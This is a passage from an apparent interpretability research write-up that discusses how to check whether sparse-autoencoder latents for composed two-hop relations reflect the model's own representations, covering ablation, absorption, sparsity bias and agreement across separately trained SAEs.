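| Ablation | Make the model fail the composed question but not either hop alone, when deleted | Latents that the model does not use, or uses for other questions too |
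| Agreement across SAEs | Reappear in dictionaries of other sizes and in new training runs | Splitting and accidents of training |

Matching the frequency of the individual hops doesn't remove the bias towards joint latents, because a joint latent still reduces the sparsity penalty more for a frequent pair than for a rare one. Researchers could measure this bias by creating artificial activations, adding up the model's separate directions for Texas, "capital" and so on at the same frequencies as in real text, and training an identical SAE on the sums. If this SAE also develops a latent for the frequent pair, finding one in the real model is weak evidence that the model itself represents the pair jointly.

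A latent that represents a composed relation, such as "grandmother", should respond to people who never appeared in the SAE's training text, so the test of unseen combinations should use new entities. The swap also needs care, because a dedicated feature on the step-by-step route could trigger two lookups, and the answer would then change with the bridge entity. Absorption can also make the swap misleading, because if the Dallas latent has absorbed the Texas direction, switching off the Texas latent leaves Texas in the activation, and the answer will seem not to depend on Texas.

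Deletion is most informative when done the way Chanin and colleagues did it for the word "short". Researchers would first remove the components for Texas and "capital" from the candidate latent's direction, then delete only what remains. If the model still fails the Dallas question but answers both single hops correctly, the latent contains something beyond its parts. If the effect disappears, the latent was probably a joint one.

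Agreement between SAEs is worth checking because separately trained SAEs can divide the same activations inconsistently, as Zhang and colleagues note. But agreement protects only against errors that vary between training runs. The five SAEs in the toy experiment had the same training objective, and all five learned latents for combinations that were not separate features in the data. Comparing them with dictionaries trained on a different objective would be a stronger check, provided that objective does not also favour joint latents.
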